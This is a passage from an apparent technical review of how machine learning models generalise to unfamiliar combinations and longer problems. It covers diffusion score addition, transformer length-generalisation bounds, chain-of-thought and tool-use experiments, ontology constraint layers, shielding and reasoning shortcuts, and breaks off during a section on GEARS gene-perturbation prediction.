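|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | no | continuous numbers, by removing noise | good |
| MAR | yes | continuous numbers, by removing noise | good |
| GIVT | yes | continuous numbers, without removing noise | slightly less good |
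| MaskGIT | yes | codes from a fixed list | poor |

The large drop came with the change from continuous numbers to codes. Farid and colleagues can only speculate about the mechanism, but one relevant difference is that a predicted number can be nearly right, while a code from a list is either right or wrong. Training MaskGIT to also predict continuous features of the hidden patches partly fixed the problem.

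DiT also usually failed on some new combinations when the experimenters hid each factor's label with 10% probability during training, even though the later requests named every factor. This is a concern for models trained on web captions, which rarely describe everything in a picture.

Language models also predict items from a fixed list, so the result might apply to them. In a preliminary test by Farid and colleagues, a small language model learned two rules for a card game separately and then had to apply both. It solved 12.3% of the problems when its intermediate steps were continuous and 4.9% when they were words. Both scores are low, and a single task is weak evidence about language models in general.

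### Why adding diffusion scores can fail

Diffusion models seem well suited to combining parts by addition. They start from random noise and remove it in small steps, using a learned function called the score. The score gives the direction in which a noisy picture's probability increases fastest. In *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026) study the effects of adding the scores for known conditions to generate samples for a new one.

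Suppose a model has learned what cells look like without drugs (P₀), with drug A (P_A) and with drug B (P_B). If A and B change separate mechanisms that don't affect each other's response, the distribution for both drugs is proportional to

P_A(x) × P_B(x) / P₀(x)

Taking logarithms turns this into a sum, so the score for both drugs is the score for A plus the score for B minus the score without drugs. The known distributions therefore determine the new one exactly, but sampling from it can still fail for two reasons.

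The first is that the sum holds for clean pictures but generally not for noisy ones, and the model needs scores at every level of noise. Suppose a measurement follows a bell curve with a variance of 20 without drugs, 10 with A and 1 with B. The formula gives a variance of 0.95 for both drugs together (1/(1/10 + 1/1 − 1/20)). In a common version of the denoising procedure, adding the scores at each step gives 0.5 instead (10 × 1/20), even if every score is exact.

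The second reason is that learned scores are unreliable where training examples are rare. Suppose two measurements each have variance 1 without drugs, drug A raises the first variance to 10, and drug B raises the second to 10. Adding exact scores would be correct here. But with both drugs, the two measurements are often large at once, which almost never happens in the training data. The table shows how far the generated samples were from the correct distribution.

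| Method | Exact scores | Scores learned from 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Adding scores | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Adding scores, with correction | 0.11 | 2.82 |

The correction is an existing method for the first problem. It generates many candidates in parallel and favours those that best fit the target. It worked well when the combination was common in the training data, but here it amplified the errors because it evaluated the candidates using the inaccurate learned scores.

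Pictures of furnished rooms gave similar results. The model could often combine a couch and a painting, which usually occupy different parts of a picture. But a couch and a coffee table can take up the same floor space, and when rooms with both were rare in training, the published samples never showed the two together, and many were badly warped. Soiffer and colleagues limit their conclusion to standard diffusion models and suggest building the structure into the model before training, as the object-based autoencoders in the previous section do.

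### Familiar states and familiar actions

A world model predicts how an environment responds to actions, so the action is one of the parts. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained world models on recordings of agents that were good at a task, then tested the models on different tasks in the same environment. In one recorded task, the agent has to push a block to a target. When the agent is far from the block, it almost always moves towards the block, so a model can predict the next picture from the current one and ignore the action.

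The test task was to avoid the block. The agent's positions and movements were individually familiar, but the recordings rarely showed it moving away from a distant block. The world model predicted poorly and was of little use for planning. The physics had not changed, but the recordings contained little evidence about what those actions would do.

Nam and colleagues built eight test tasks of this kind from four environments. To make sure that only the combinations were unfamiliar, they checked that at least 95% of the test values for each factor fell within the range and density of the training values. Prediction and planning got worse on the new tasks even when the models received the objects' true positions instead of images, so errors in interpreting images cannot be the only cause.

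Grounding a symbol means linking it to what it stands for, such as recognising a handwritten 3 as the number 3. Some researchers who combine neural networks with logic have assumed that a network which grounds symbols correctly will also be able to reason with them in new combinations. Shahid and Rothe (2026) tested this assumption on logic puzzles such as Sudoku in *Grounding vs. Compositionality*. They compared a model trained for grounding alone with one that also refined its answer step by step under the puzzle's rules, and report that only the second generalised well.

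The paper calls this result conclusive, but the "grounding-only" model's task already included reasoning, because it was trained to produce finished puzzle solutions from a picture in one step. The result is better evidence that applying rules step by step helps than of a general limit on what grounding provides. Two of the three tests also required more than recombining known parts. One used clues from 5 to 9 after training on clues from 0 to 4, and another added arithmetic rules that were absent from training.

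## Problems longer or deeper than those in training

A problem made only of familiar parts can still be new if it repeats known steps more often, or nests them more deeply, than any problem in the training data. For example, a model trained to add 15-digit numbers may have to add 20-digit ones. The digits and the carrying rule are the same, but the model has to apply the rule more times. Length generalisation means producing correct output on inputs longer than those in training.

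### How errors add up

If a system gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent and never corrected, it has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of getting all the steps right in a 100-step problem. Raising that chance to 90% requires about 99.9% accuracy per step.

Checking can have the same effect. Suppose a checker catches nine errors out of ten, and the model repeats each step where one is caught. The share of steps with an uncorrected error falls from 1% to about 0.1%, so 100 steps succeed about 90% of the time. But this only works if a second attempt has a fresh chance of being right. A model that has learned the wrong rule for carrying will make the same mistake again, and a checker that has learned the same rule won't catch it.

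Errors at different steps also may not be independent. A model that gets every step wrong in 1% of problems and every step right in the rest has the same 1% error rate per step, but it solves 99% of problems of any length.

*Faith and Fate* (2023) applies this reasoning to long multiplication, which produces one row for each digit of the second number and then adds the rows. The paper proves that if each row has a fixed chance of being wrong, the final answer is almost certain to be wrong for long enough numbers, even if the addition is perfect. Wrong rows could cancel out, but the chance of this approaches zero as the numbers get longer.

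The theorem allows for improvement through lower error rates, correction or exact calculation. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) reports the first strong length generalisation on addition in transformers trained from scratch. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) breaks algorithms, including multiplication, into written steps that each copy the previous one with a small change. Models that can run code can use Python to multiply whole numbers of any practical length exactly. Without such tools, models can still fail at long calculations, as a 2026 experiment described below shows.

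### Which tasks carry over to longer inputs

Length generalisation varies greatly between tasks. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which transformers could copy strings longer than those in training if no token occurred twice, but failed when tokens repeated. A likely reason is that a transformer can copy by finding its most recent output in the original string and writing the token that follows. If that output occurs twice in the original, this rule doesn't determine which token to write next.

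*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* conjectures that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have a short program in RASP-L. This is a restricted version of RASP, a programming language designed to describe the computations a transformer can perform. But training is not guaranteed to find a short program even when one exists. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) warns that a large, randomly initialised transformer may mix many computations together instead.

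In 2025, Xinting Huang and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for C-RASP, a related language based on counting. For example, a C-RASP program can check that brackets are balanced and nested at most four deep. It counts the opening and closing brackets, and checks that the opening count minus the closing count always stays between zero and four and is zero at the end. The theorem assumes an idealised learning procedure and does not give the length of training inputs it needs.

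### How long the training examples must be

Izzo and colleagues proved the first bounds on that length. They replace every long input with a short one on which the learned model and the correct one each give nearly the same output as on the long input. For example, if the output depends only on the share of ones, ten symbols with three ones can replace a million symbols with 30% ones. So if the two models agree on all short inputs, they must nearly agree on the long ones.

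For one-layer transformers, part of the bound on how long training examples need to be grows with the sixth power of the number of distinct tokens and the inverse square of the permitted error. The bound is an upper limit, so shorter examples may be enough. In small experiments, the error levelled off as test inputs got longer, and it did so at a lower value after training on longer inputs.

No such formula exists for C-RASP in general. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient training length from a program's size, even for programs with only two levels of counting. The result also applies to transformers with two or more layers if the precision of their attention can grow with the input.

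The proof uses equations whose solutions must be whole numbers. For each equation, there is a program that accepts a string only if the counts of its letters solve the equation. For x² = 61y² + 1 with y at least 1, the smallest solution is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980, so the program rejects every string with fewer than about two billion letters. No shorter training example could distinguish it from a program that rejects everything. No algorithm can decide for every such equation whether it has a solution, so none can calculate a training length that is always sufficient.

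Real transformers run at fixed precision, and for these Yang and colleagues give a bound on how long the training strings need to be. The bound is exponential in the size of the program, and in the worst case some training strings must be that long.

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) also considers how many training strings are needed. It compares a learned fixed-precision transformer with the correct one as both read a string. The comparison has a finite set of states and never returns to one it has left. If it can change state at most C times, and the two transformers agree on every string of up to C letters, then they agree on all strings.

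A random string may need more than C letters to go through all the changes. With an alphabet of s letters, each new letter causes a change with probability at least 1/s until no more changes are possible. The probability that K letters are enough is therefore at least a(K), the probability of C or more successes in K trials that each succeed with probability 1/s. The error bound is proportional to 1/(N × a(K)), where N is the number of training strings. The table shows a case with a two-letter alphabet and C = 10.

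| Training length K | a(K) | Strings needed, relative to very long training strings |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or less | 0 | no guarantee |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1,024 times as many |
| 15 | 15% | 6.6 times |
| 20 | 59% | 1.7 times |
| 30 | 98% | 1.02 times |

Increasing the length from 10 to 20 reduces the number of strings needed by a factor of about 600, but going from 20 to 30 helps much less. For a large language model, the paper's formulas would make C astronomically large, so the result is more useful for justifying long examples than for calculating how long they should be. Yang and colleagues cite experiments on addition that fit this advice. Models with up to 3 billion parameters trained on 15-digit numbers could not add 20-digit ones, but training on 30-digit numbers allowed generalisation to 60 digits.

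All three papers assume that training reaches an ideal or nearly ideal solution:

| Paper | Transformers covered | What training must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Izzo and colleagues | One layer at finite precision, or two layers at infinite precision | A close match to the correct outputs on all shorter inputs (on average, in one theorem) |
| Yang and colleagues | Those equivalent to C-RASP, or with fixed precision | A perfect fit to every possible string up to the limit, by a program of limited size |
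| Henry and colleagues | Any number of layers, fixed precision, no encoding of position | A perfect fit to a random sample of strings |

The positive results assume a perfect learner. Real training adjusts weights gradually and may stop at an imperfect fit, so those results don't directly apply to trained models. The same assumption strengthens the negative result of Yang and colleagues, because if a perfect learner with every short example has no computable limit, a less capable one has none either.

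### Writing out the steps

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a language model writes intermediate steps before its answer. This turns one long calculation into many short ones, each of which may resemble ones in its training data.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training models from scratch, so the researchers knew exactly what the training data contained. The tasks used two operations on strings of letters. One replaced each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, and the other moved the first letter to the end of the string. Models trained only on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often because they added or dropped letters to match the trained length. Models trained on problems with a fixed number of steps also failed when that number changed.

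A model was trained on every two-step sequence except moving the first letter twice. When tested on that sequence, it wrote the correct intermediate steps every time but reached the correct answer in only 0.01% of cases. Fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B showed similar trends.

Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution is too broad for these experiments, because the training data contained little evidence that length can vary. A model that has only seen four-letter strings may learn that answers have four letters, just as the CoinRun agent learned to go right.

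Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) obtained much better results in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a pre-trained model, on sequences of six symbols with five operations, such as reversing a sequence or removing duplicates. Each written step included the current sequence and the remaining operations. The table shows accuracy on problems of different lengths.

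| Training examples | Steps written out | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| 3 steps | yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| 3 and 5 steps | yes | 100% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| 3 steps | no | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

Accumulating errors explain only a small part of the decline. If the model trained on three steps had kept the same accuracy per step, it would have solved 98% of the nine-step problems (0.993³), not 79%. Its error rate per step was about 11 times as high on nine-step problems as on three-step problems. One probable reason is that the nine-step problems begin with a list of nine operations, which is longer than any list in training, so the individual steps are unfamiliar too.

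Liang and colleagues prove that the average error on the final answer is at most the sum of the steps' average errors, multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of tokens per step but not on the number of steps. The sum can still grow with every step. This version of the theorem does not require ideal training, but it measures each step's error on the inputs that occur in the longer problem. If those inputs differ from the training inputs, each step adds a further term to the bound.

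The theorem also requires each written state to contain everything the next step needs. To test this, the experimenters left the remaining operations and the current input out of the written steps. In models that had seen one of the operations only in single-step examples, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85.4% to 67.6%.

### Running code instead of calculating

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tests whether running code prevents failures at greater depth. The models had to recover a hidden formula one term at a time. Each term is 1 if its own switch and three particular input bits are all 1, and the formula outputs whether an odd number of terms are 1. At each step, the model received 32 examples and the terms recovered so far, and had to find the three input bits of the next term. Depth is the number of terms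 already recovered. The model had to work out what those terms contributed to each example, remove that contribution and find which three bits explained the rest.

| Depth | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, with code | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
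| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

(Four further requests to GPT-5.6 Sol at depth 255 failed because of server errors.)

The collapse without tools is roughly what we would expect from accumulating errors. At depth 255, about half the known terms are switched on in each example, so the 32 examples require about 4,080 small evaluations. If each were right 99.9% of the time and errors were independent, all of them would be right in less than 2% of attempts. Code does not have this problem, and the program need not get longer as the depth increases.

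Another experiment separated the effect of running code from the effect of revising an answer. Two small Qwen models first solved a step at depth 31 with code. They then had to solve the next step without running anything, although the successful program was still in their context and they could revise their answer up to three times. Accuracy stayed below 0.5%, about chance, so revision without execution did not help.

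Every question in the benchmark supplied the correct earlier terms, so these scores measure how well a model handles more work within one step, not how its own mistakes would accumulate over a whole reconstruction. The remedy also requires a task that a program can carry out, as in the earlier experiments with unfamiliar programming languages.

### Is exactness the dividing line?

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) offers a general explanation for such results. It proposes that a system generalises outside its training distribution only if what it computes has the same structure as the process that generated the data. The formula x² meets this criterion because it is right for every number. A ReLU network fitted to x² does not, however accurate it is within the training range, because it is made of straight pieces. Under this criterion, a system may find the right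 structure by approximate methods, but it must execute that structure exactly when it makes a prediction.

The criterion implies that an output is limited by every fitted component used to compute it, but not by fitted components elsewhere in the system. Exact components add no error of their own. In a chain of fitted components, later steps can magnify earlier errors. If every step adds an error of 0.0001 and doubles the error it receives, the total after 20 steps can reach about 105.

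The results with code fit this account well, because the interpreter does the long calculation exactly. The model still writes the program, so the model's limits affect the answer, but writing one short program is a much smaller task than performing thousands of evaluations.

The error formula above fits chain-of-thought reasoning less well, because it treats errors as numbers that pass from step to step, while a written step consists of tokens. A model that always writes the most probable token writes the same one whether it gives that token a probability of 90% or 100%, so small numerical errors disappear at every step and only wrong tokens carry over. The criterion also concerns exact agreement, so it does not explain why Qwen3-4B solved 79% of nine-step problems when it wrote out its steps and 5% when it didn't. For many uses, that difference matters more than whether either version is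 exact.

Rocha and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion is not a theorem. They would consider it refuted if a differentiable system relied on a fitted approximation and still agreed exactly with a mechanism that isn't piecewise linear, on shifts chosen to make it fail. The theorem of Henry and colleagues shows why such a refutation could be hard to establish. If a transformer with learned weights matches the correct one on all strings up to length C, it is exact on every longer string. Rocha and colleagues could reply that such a network has the right structure and is no longer an approximation, but then any network could be called exact after it succeeds. The criterion is most useful when someone can check the structure in advance, which is possible for a short program but rarely for the weights of a large network.

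## What ontology constraints guarantee about a model's outputs

A program can make a model's outputs satisfy an ontology's axioms on every input, although, as noted earlier, such outputs can still be false. The value of this guarantee depends on which errors the axioms exclude and on whether the model attaches the right meaning to the concepts in them. (The next section covers a different use of ontologies, predicting classes that have no training examples.)

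### What the axioms exclude

An ontology might have five classes: animal, dog, cat, vehicle and car. *Lattice-Based ALC Ontology Embeddings with Saturation* (Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf, 2023) gives the standard definitions, in which each class is a set of things and each relation is a set of pairs of things.

| Kind of axiom | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Subclass | Every dog is an animal, every cat is an animal, and every car is a vehicle. | The set of dogs lies inside the set of animals, and so on. |
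| Disjointness | No dog is a cat, and no animal is a vehicle. | The two sets have no members in common. |
| Domain and range of a relation | "Has parent" links animals to animals. | If x has parent y, then x and y are both animals. |
| Existence | Every dog has a parent that is an animal. | "Has parent" links each dog to at least one animal. |

A model that answers yes or no for each of the five classes has 32 possible outputs. The subclass axioms permit 15 of them, and the disjointness axioms reduce this to six: no class, animal, animal and dog, animal and cat, vehicle, and vehicle and car.

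Axioms about relations exclude fewer outputs on their own. *Ontology Embedding* (Chen, Mashkova and colleagues, 2024) explains that a program called a reasoner uses such axioms to infer new facts. If a model outputs "Rex has parent Bella", the reasoner infers that both are animals. This leads to a contradiction only if the model also labels Rex a car, because cars are vehicles and no vehicle is an animal. Existence axioms exclude even less, because an output that mentions no parent for Rex does not imply that Rex has none.

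### Penalties and layers

Training can penalise outputs that violate the axioms. A common penalty, the semantic loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the output satisfies the axioms. Suppose a network gives a picture a score of 0.8 for dog and 0.3 for animal, and treats the two answers as independent. The probability of "dog but not animal" is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so the penalty is −ln(0.44), or 0.82. Raising the animal score to 0.9 would reduce the penalty to 0.08.

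Training minimises the usual error plus a multiple of this penalty, so some violations may remain if removing them would increase the error. After training, the network runs without the axioms. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a network with a penalty of exactly zero in training may violate the axioms on unfamiliar inputs.

Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf's own method has a similar limit. It represents every class as a list of numbers, and the training loss penalizes any number for a subclass that is larger than the matching number for its superclass. They prove that the lists preserve every subclass relation in the ontology if the loss is exactly zero, but some relations may be violated if it is only small.

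The alternative is a layer that applies the axioms every time the model runs. The table compares a penalty with three methods that also use the axioms after training.

| Method | Uses axioms after training | Can an output violate them? |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic loss | no | yes |
| Logic Tensor Networks, which use degrees of truth between 0 and 1 | yes | sometimes |
| DeepProbLog, which gives inconsistent answers a probability of zero | yes | no |
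| The hierarchical layer described below | yes | no, for subclass axioms |

### The hierarchical layer

Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2020), in *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks*, enforce subclass axioms with a single operation. If h_B is the network's original score for class B, the layer gives class A the score

s_A = max h_B, over A itself and all its subclasses

In the example, dog keeps its score of 0.8 and animal rises from 0.3 to 0.8. Every subclass of dog is also a subclass of animal, so the maximum for animal is taken over all the scores used for dog and can't be lower. The program assigns every label whose score reaches a threshold, so it never outputs "dog" without "animal", whatever the threshold. The proof does not depend on the network's weights or the picture, so it holds for random noise as well as for a photograph of a dog.

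The layer requires a matching change to the training loss. Suppose a picture of a horse gets 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for animal. The layer raises the animal score to 0.3, the score for dog. Because a horse is an animal, training with the usual loss pushes this score up by making the network more confident that the horse is a dog. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz therefore use only classes that the example belongs to when they calculate the loss for a correct label. Training then lowers the dog score and raises the network's own score for animal.

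This matters more in deep hierarchies. If dog had ten superclasses that all applied to the horse, and dog had the highest score, the usual loss would lower the dog score only if it was above 0.91.

Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz tested their method on 20 data sets, mostly about the functions of genes, and it outperformed four other methods on 17 of them. They measured accuracy by the area under a precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. Their method scored from 0.195 to 0.956, although the guarantee was the same on every data set.

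A comparison on eight of the gene data sets also shows that consistency implies little about accuracy. None of the three versions compared could violate the hierarchy, but their average scores differed. An ordinary network with a correction added after training averaged 0.225, the maximum layer raised this to 0.237, and the matching loss raised it to 0.241.

### Consistent and wrong

Suppose the picture with scores of 0.8 for dog and 0.3 for animal actually shows a car. With a threshold of 0.5, the original network outputs one false label, "dog". The layer raises the animal score, which was correctly low, so the output becomes "dog, animal", which is consistent but contains two false labels. The disagreement between the original scores could have been a sign that the picture was unfamiliar, so it is worth recording before the layer removes it.

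Lowering dog to 0.3 would also satisfy the axiom and remove the false label, but if the picture showed a dog, it would remove a correct one. The axiom alone gives no reason to prefer either repair.

A constraint excludes a set of outputs, and its value depends on how many of the model's errors are in that set. Suppose a model is wrong on a share e of inputs, and a share v of those errors violate the axioms. A layer that changes only outputs that violate the axioms cannot reduce the error rate below (1 − v) × e. If the model is wrong on 40% of pictures from a new camera and a quarter of those errors violate the axioms, at least 30% of its outputs will still be wrong. The error rate may be higher, because a repaired output can also be wrong. A developer can measure v on test data, but v may differ on unfamiliar inputs.

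The number of excluded outputs is a poor guide to this value. The five-class ontology excludes 26 of 32 outputs, but a model that confidently labels every car "dog, animal" never produces an excluded one. The rules of Sudoku are much more useful because a proper puzzle has only one solution. If a program reads the clues correctly, any answer that satisfies the rules is right.

The axioms must also be true of whatever the labels describe. "No animal is a vehicle" is reasonable for single objects. But if the labels describe whole photographs, a photograph of a dog sitting in a car should be labelled both "animal" and "vehicle", and a layer that enforced the axiom would prevent that correct output.

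### Shielding

Shielding applies the same idea to actions. A shield is a program that checks an agent's proposed actions against a formal specification and blocks or replaces any that violate it. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that a shield can also operate during training, when an agent might otherwise learn about danger by causing an accident.

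Like the guardrail described earlier, a shield can enforce a rule such as "never enter a crossing with a pedestrian on it" however strangely the agent behaves. But it usually relies on a trained network to detect the pedestrian. If that network misses one pedestrian in 1,000 on ordinary streets but one in 20 when people wear carnival costumes, the shield could let the car enter the crossing in up to 5% of cases where a pedestrian in costume is on it. Marra and colleagues therefore suggest probabilistic guarantees where perception is uncertain.

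A shield may also have to check several steps ahead. Blocking "continue" one metre before a crossing is useless if the car needs 20 metres to stop, so the shield must reject the earlier action that would make a violation unavoidable. This requires a model of how the car and its surroundings behave, and the computation can grow quickly with the number of steps.

Shields prevent forbidden actions but do not give an agent the right goal. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin broke no safety rule, so a shield against dangerous moves would not have stopped it.

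### Reasoning shortcuts

The car in the shielding example needs a network whose concept "pedestrian" corresponds to actual pedestrians. A neurosymbolic model combines a network with explicit rules. Typically, the network recognises concepts such as "pedestrian" and "red light", and a rule uses them to derive an answer, such as "stop". Labelling concepts is expensive, so the training data often contain only the answers. The model can then learn a reasoning shortcut, in which it gets the answers right but its concepts have the wrong meanings.

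In an example from Marra and colleagues, a network classifies three pictures of digits, and training requires only that the first two digits sum to the third. The network can satisfy this rule by classifying every picture as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0.

Training on known sums helps a network learn to read digits but may not be enough. Suppose the training set contains only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, with the digits shown as pictures and the sums as numbers. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right. There are 60 ways of reading the four digits that fit the data, and only one is correct. Given pictures of 2 and 4 to add, the network with the wrong readings answers 7. Both digits are familiar and the rule for combining them is right, but the network gets the new combination wrong because the training data did not determine what each digit contributes. The theorems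 on new combinations described earlier exclude this failure by requiring each part to appear with enough different partners.

More data does not always help. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, describe a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still makes the right decision in every case, so even a training set that covers every combination does not expose the error. If engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance drives on when there are pedestrians on the road. This can happen even when the street scenes are just like those in training, because only the rule has changed.

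*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) attributes shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints. Here, swapping "pedestrian" and "red light" leaves the stopping rule unchanged, so a network that confuses the two still satisfies it. A formula from the 2023 paper by Marconato and colleagues gives the number of shortcuts. Three of the four possible combinations lead to "stop": a pedestrian, a red light, or both. If the network can map each of these to any of the three, 3³ = 27 mappings always give the right decision, and the 26 incorrect ones are shortcuts.

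Shortcuts also weaken formal verification. A proof that the car always stops when its "pedestrian" concept is active does not protect pedestrians who activate its "red light" concept instead, even though the proof is still valid and every output may still comply with the rules.

### Remedies for shortcuts

Restricting how the network reads its input can remove many shortcuts. The 2023 experiments included a digit-addition task whose training set covered all 100 pairs. When the network could read both digits together, between 83% and 100% of the well-trained models had learned a shortcut, depending on the method. When it had to read each digit separately, none had. We would expect this, because the training set includes every digit added to itself. If a network reads every 4 the same way and 4 + 4 must equal 8, it has to read 4 correctly.

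Separate reading was not enough when the training set contained only 16 of the 100 pairs, each with two even or two odd digits. DeepProbLog then scored 85.1 out of 100 on the sums but only 0.1 on the digits. (These are F1 scores.) The experimenters tried several additions:

- Concept labels left the digit score at 0.1.
- Concept labels and a penalty that encouraged the network to use all digits equally often raised it to 88.0.
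- A further requirement, that a second network reconstruct the pictures from the concepts and some information about handwriting style, raised it to 96.2.

Reconstruction discourages the network from reading two different digits as the same one, but it doesn't prevent the network from swapping them. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) discusses the limits of both reconstruction and concept labels.

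Concept labels helped more on BDD-OIA, a set of real driving scenes with 21 concepts. DeepProbLog's concept score rose from 39.4 to 60.5, while its score for driving actions fell from 71.4 to 68.2. Part of the problem was that, in many scenes where the correct action was to turn left, the annotations wrongly marked the relevant concepts as absent, and the network learned that error. If the training data include correct labels for every concept in every possible combination, only the intended meanings fit the data, but such data are rarely affordable.

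Another remedy is to train on several tasks that use the same concepts. If two digits sum to 5, they could be 0 and 5, 1 and 4, or 2 and 3. If their product must also be 6, only 2 and 3 remain, and other pairs can show which digit is the 2 and which is the 3. The table gives the digit scores from an experiment with three pairs of digits.

| Training task | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
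|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Products | 37.6 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
| Both | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.3 |

This is the strongest result for any remedy on an incomplete training set, but it requires a second task that separates the confused concepts. For the car, examples of correct emergency driving would separate pedestrians from red lights, because the correct response to each differs in an emergency.

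If the available data cannot settle a concept's meaning, a model can still represent the ambiguity. Suppose a pedestrian is on the road, and the model gives a 50% probability to "pedestrian only" and 50% to "red light only". Either way the car should stop, so the model gives stopping a probability of 100%, and its uncertainty about the concepts does not increase the training loss. Under the ambulance rule, however, it would give only a 50% probability that the car could drive on, which is a good reason to ask for help. Engineers can also use the uncertainty to find which concepts need labels.

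Part of the argument for this remedy is mathematical. Marconato and colleagues prove that, for methods based on probabilistic logic, a mixture of solutions that fit the data perfectly also fits perfectly. But some models can't represent the mixture because they predict each concept independently. If such a model assigns 50% probability to "pedestrian" and 50% to "red light", it assigns 25% to neither, and so only 75% to the car having to stop. Training therefore pushes it away from these probabilities. In their 2025 overview, Marconato and colleagues describe ensembles and diffusion models as ways to represent such ambiguity. An ensemble helps only if its members learn different meanings for the concepts, since networks with the same shortcut would all agree.

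The overview also includes a theorem that guarantees correct concepts. It assumes that each input determines its concepts, that the concepts determine the answer, and that hedging between concepts with different answers never makes the model more confident. Under these assumptions, if no shortcut of the kind counted above exists, any model that fits the answers perfectly must also recognise the concepts correctly. The guarantee covers only inputs that the training distribution can produce, so a network that recognises every pedestrian in that distribution could still miss one in a carnival costume.

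### The cost of exact enforcement

Enforcing a class hierarchy takes little computation. On gene data sets with about 500 classes, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz's model took about 2 milliseconds per batch. The layer that enforces the hierarchy only has to find a maximum for each class, and the number of parameters does not grow with the hierarchy's depth. Reasoning about an ontology can also be efficient if its language is limited. Chen and colleagues note that reasoning takes polynomial time in EL++, a language used for large ontologies such as the medical vocabulary SNOMED CT.

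Probabilities under arbitrary logical rules are much harder to calculate. To find the probability of an answer, DeepProbLog must add up the probabilities of every combination of concepts that leads to it. The 21 yes-or-no concepts in the driving data have about 2 million combinations, and 100 concepts would have about 10³⁰. The general problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. A program can often avoid listing every combination by compiling the rules into a circuit that reuses shared calculations. Evaluating the circuit takes time proportional to its size, but in the worst case the circuit grows exponentially with the length of the rules.

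Approximation can reduce computation and sometimes still preserve the guarantee. Marra and colleagues describe methods that calculate a lower and an upper bound on a probability and narrow them until the user stops. If the permitted probability of a violation is 1% and the bounds are 0.2% and 0.9%, the program can stop because the upper bound is already below the limit. Developers can also use a fast approximation during training and check only the final output exactly. Testing whether one complete output satisfies a list of logical rules is usually fast, even when finding the most probable valid output is slow. If the output fails, the program can reject it, provided that the system can safely continue without an answer.

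## Predicting unseen gene perturbations and protein functions

Biology offers the strongest test of whether known structure helps with unseen cases. Biologists maintain the Gene Ontology, a formal list of over 50,000 classes describing what genes and proteins do. *DeepGOZero* (Kulmanov and Hoehndorf, 2022) reports that around 12,000 of the ontology's axioms define one class in terms of others, and more than 500,000 state other facts about the classes. Laboratories can also alter genes singly and in pairs and measure the effects, so researchers can hide some results from a model and check its predictions against them.

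Good predictions would be valuable because nobody can run all the experiments. In *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations*, Yu, Qian and colleagues (2025) count more than 200 million ways to alter one or two human genes.

### How GEARS uses the ontology

A cell expresses a gene by making RNA from it. To perturb a gene, experimenters raise or lower its expression, usually with the gene-targeting technique CRISPR. They then measure the RNA from thousands of genes in the same cells. The task is to predict what these measurements would be after perturbing a gene that nobody has perturbed, or a pair of genes that nobody has perturbed together.

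GEARS, a neural network that Roohani, Huang and Leskovec (2023), in *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, introduced, relies on the idea that genes in similar pathways have similar effects when perturbed. If N_u and N_v are the sets of ontology annotations for genes u and v, the similarity of the genes is the Jaccard index:

J(u, v) = |N_u ∩ N_v| / |N_u ∪ N_v|

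This is the number of annotations the genes share, divided by the number that at least one of them has. The table shows an invented example in which nobody has perturbed gene U.

| Gene | Annotations | Similarity to U |
|---|---|---|
| U | DNA repair, stress response, regulation of cell division, positive regulation of cell division | |
| A | DNA repair, stress response, regulation of cell division, negative regulation of cell division | 3/5 = 0.6 |
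| B | DNA repair, fat transport | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| C | fat transport | 0/5 = 0 |

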